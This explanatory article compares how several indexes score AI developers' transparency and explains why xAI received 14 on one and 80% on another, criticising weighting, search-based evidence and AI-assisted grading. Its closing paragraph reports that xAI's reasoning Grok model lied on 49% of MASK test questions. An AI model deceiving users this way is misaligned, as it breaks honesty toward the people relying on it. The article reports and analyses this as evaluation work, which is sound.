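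A company's score for the security of its model weights can rise from zero to one without any known change in its conduct. In the White House study, 11 of the 16 companies got no points for this commitment. (The count is safer to use than the average, which the paper gives as both 17% and 22.9%.) In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures to prevent the theft of their weights. Wan and colleagues attribute the higher number to new disclosures that companies made because of the index. Some of these companies may have had the same protections before they disclosed them.

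A zero may also reflect the country where a company works. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI received failing overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The institute cautioned that it had scored them on norms, such as self-governance, that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. A company that answers mainly to a regulator has less reason to publish its own safety rules.

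### Why xAI got both 14 and 80

The two assessments covered different models. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues averaged results across xAI's models and cited the Grok 4.1 card as an example of the company's documentation.

xAI also published more documents between the two assessments. The researchers behind the Transparency Index compiled their report on the company in May and June 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that Grok 4 came out in July without a system card. xAI's card for that model is dated 20 August, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November.

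But newer models and documents can't explain the whole gap, because the Atlas and the Index also score the same model, Grok 3, very differently. The AI Transparency Atlas dashboard gives it 90% for details of the model and 60% for information about its data. The Transparency Index gave it no points for basic information about the model, how xAI acquired its data, or the properties of that data.

The criteria explain much of the remaining difference. About a third of the Transparency Index concerns data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and critical risks. The Grok 4.1 card suits this weighting because most of its six pages concern refusals, attempts to bypass safeguards, deception, sycophancy, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. These subjects carry about 31 of the Atlas's 100 marks. The Transparency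 Index gives one point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results.

The Atlas also accepts less detail than the Transparency Index. Three language models label the information on each subject as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the Atlas uses the majority label. The Grok 4.1 card covers training data in one paragraph, which lists data from the public internet, third parties, and users or contractors, as well as data xAI generated itself. OpenAI gave a similar list for its o3 model, and the Transparency Index gave the company zero for not clearly stating how it acquired the data.

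Finally, the Atlas may count documents about the wrong model. Its software searches the web for each subject, and a search about Grok 3 could return a page about Grok 4. *ES-Trace* (2026), which proposes a way to trace claims to their documents, points out that the Atlas relies on search results rather than on the sources a model's own documentation cites. It also criticises the Transparency Index and similar measures because they don't generally establish whether a document describes the specific model they assess.

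The Atlas costs less than $3 to run for all 50 models, but Mamirov and colleagues don't compare its scores with those of human experts. Wan and colleagues found that their own AI agent sometimes mistook irrelevant material for evidence, which would raise scores if left uncorrected. The Atlas is also described as having 23 subsections but lists 36. The 14 is therefore better supported than the 80%, as long as readers take the 14 as a score for what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 by 2025.

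Neither number measures how well a model did in its safety tests. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that the version which reasons before answering lied on 49% of the questions in the MASK test, compared with 43% for Grok 4. The 49% rate is one percentage point below the limit in the framework xAI published in August. In the Atlas, xAI can earn marks for reporting 49% just as it could for reporting 5%.
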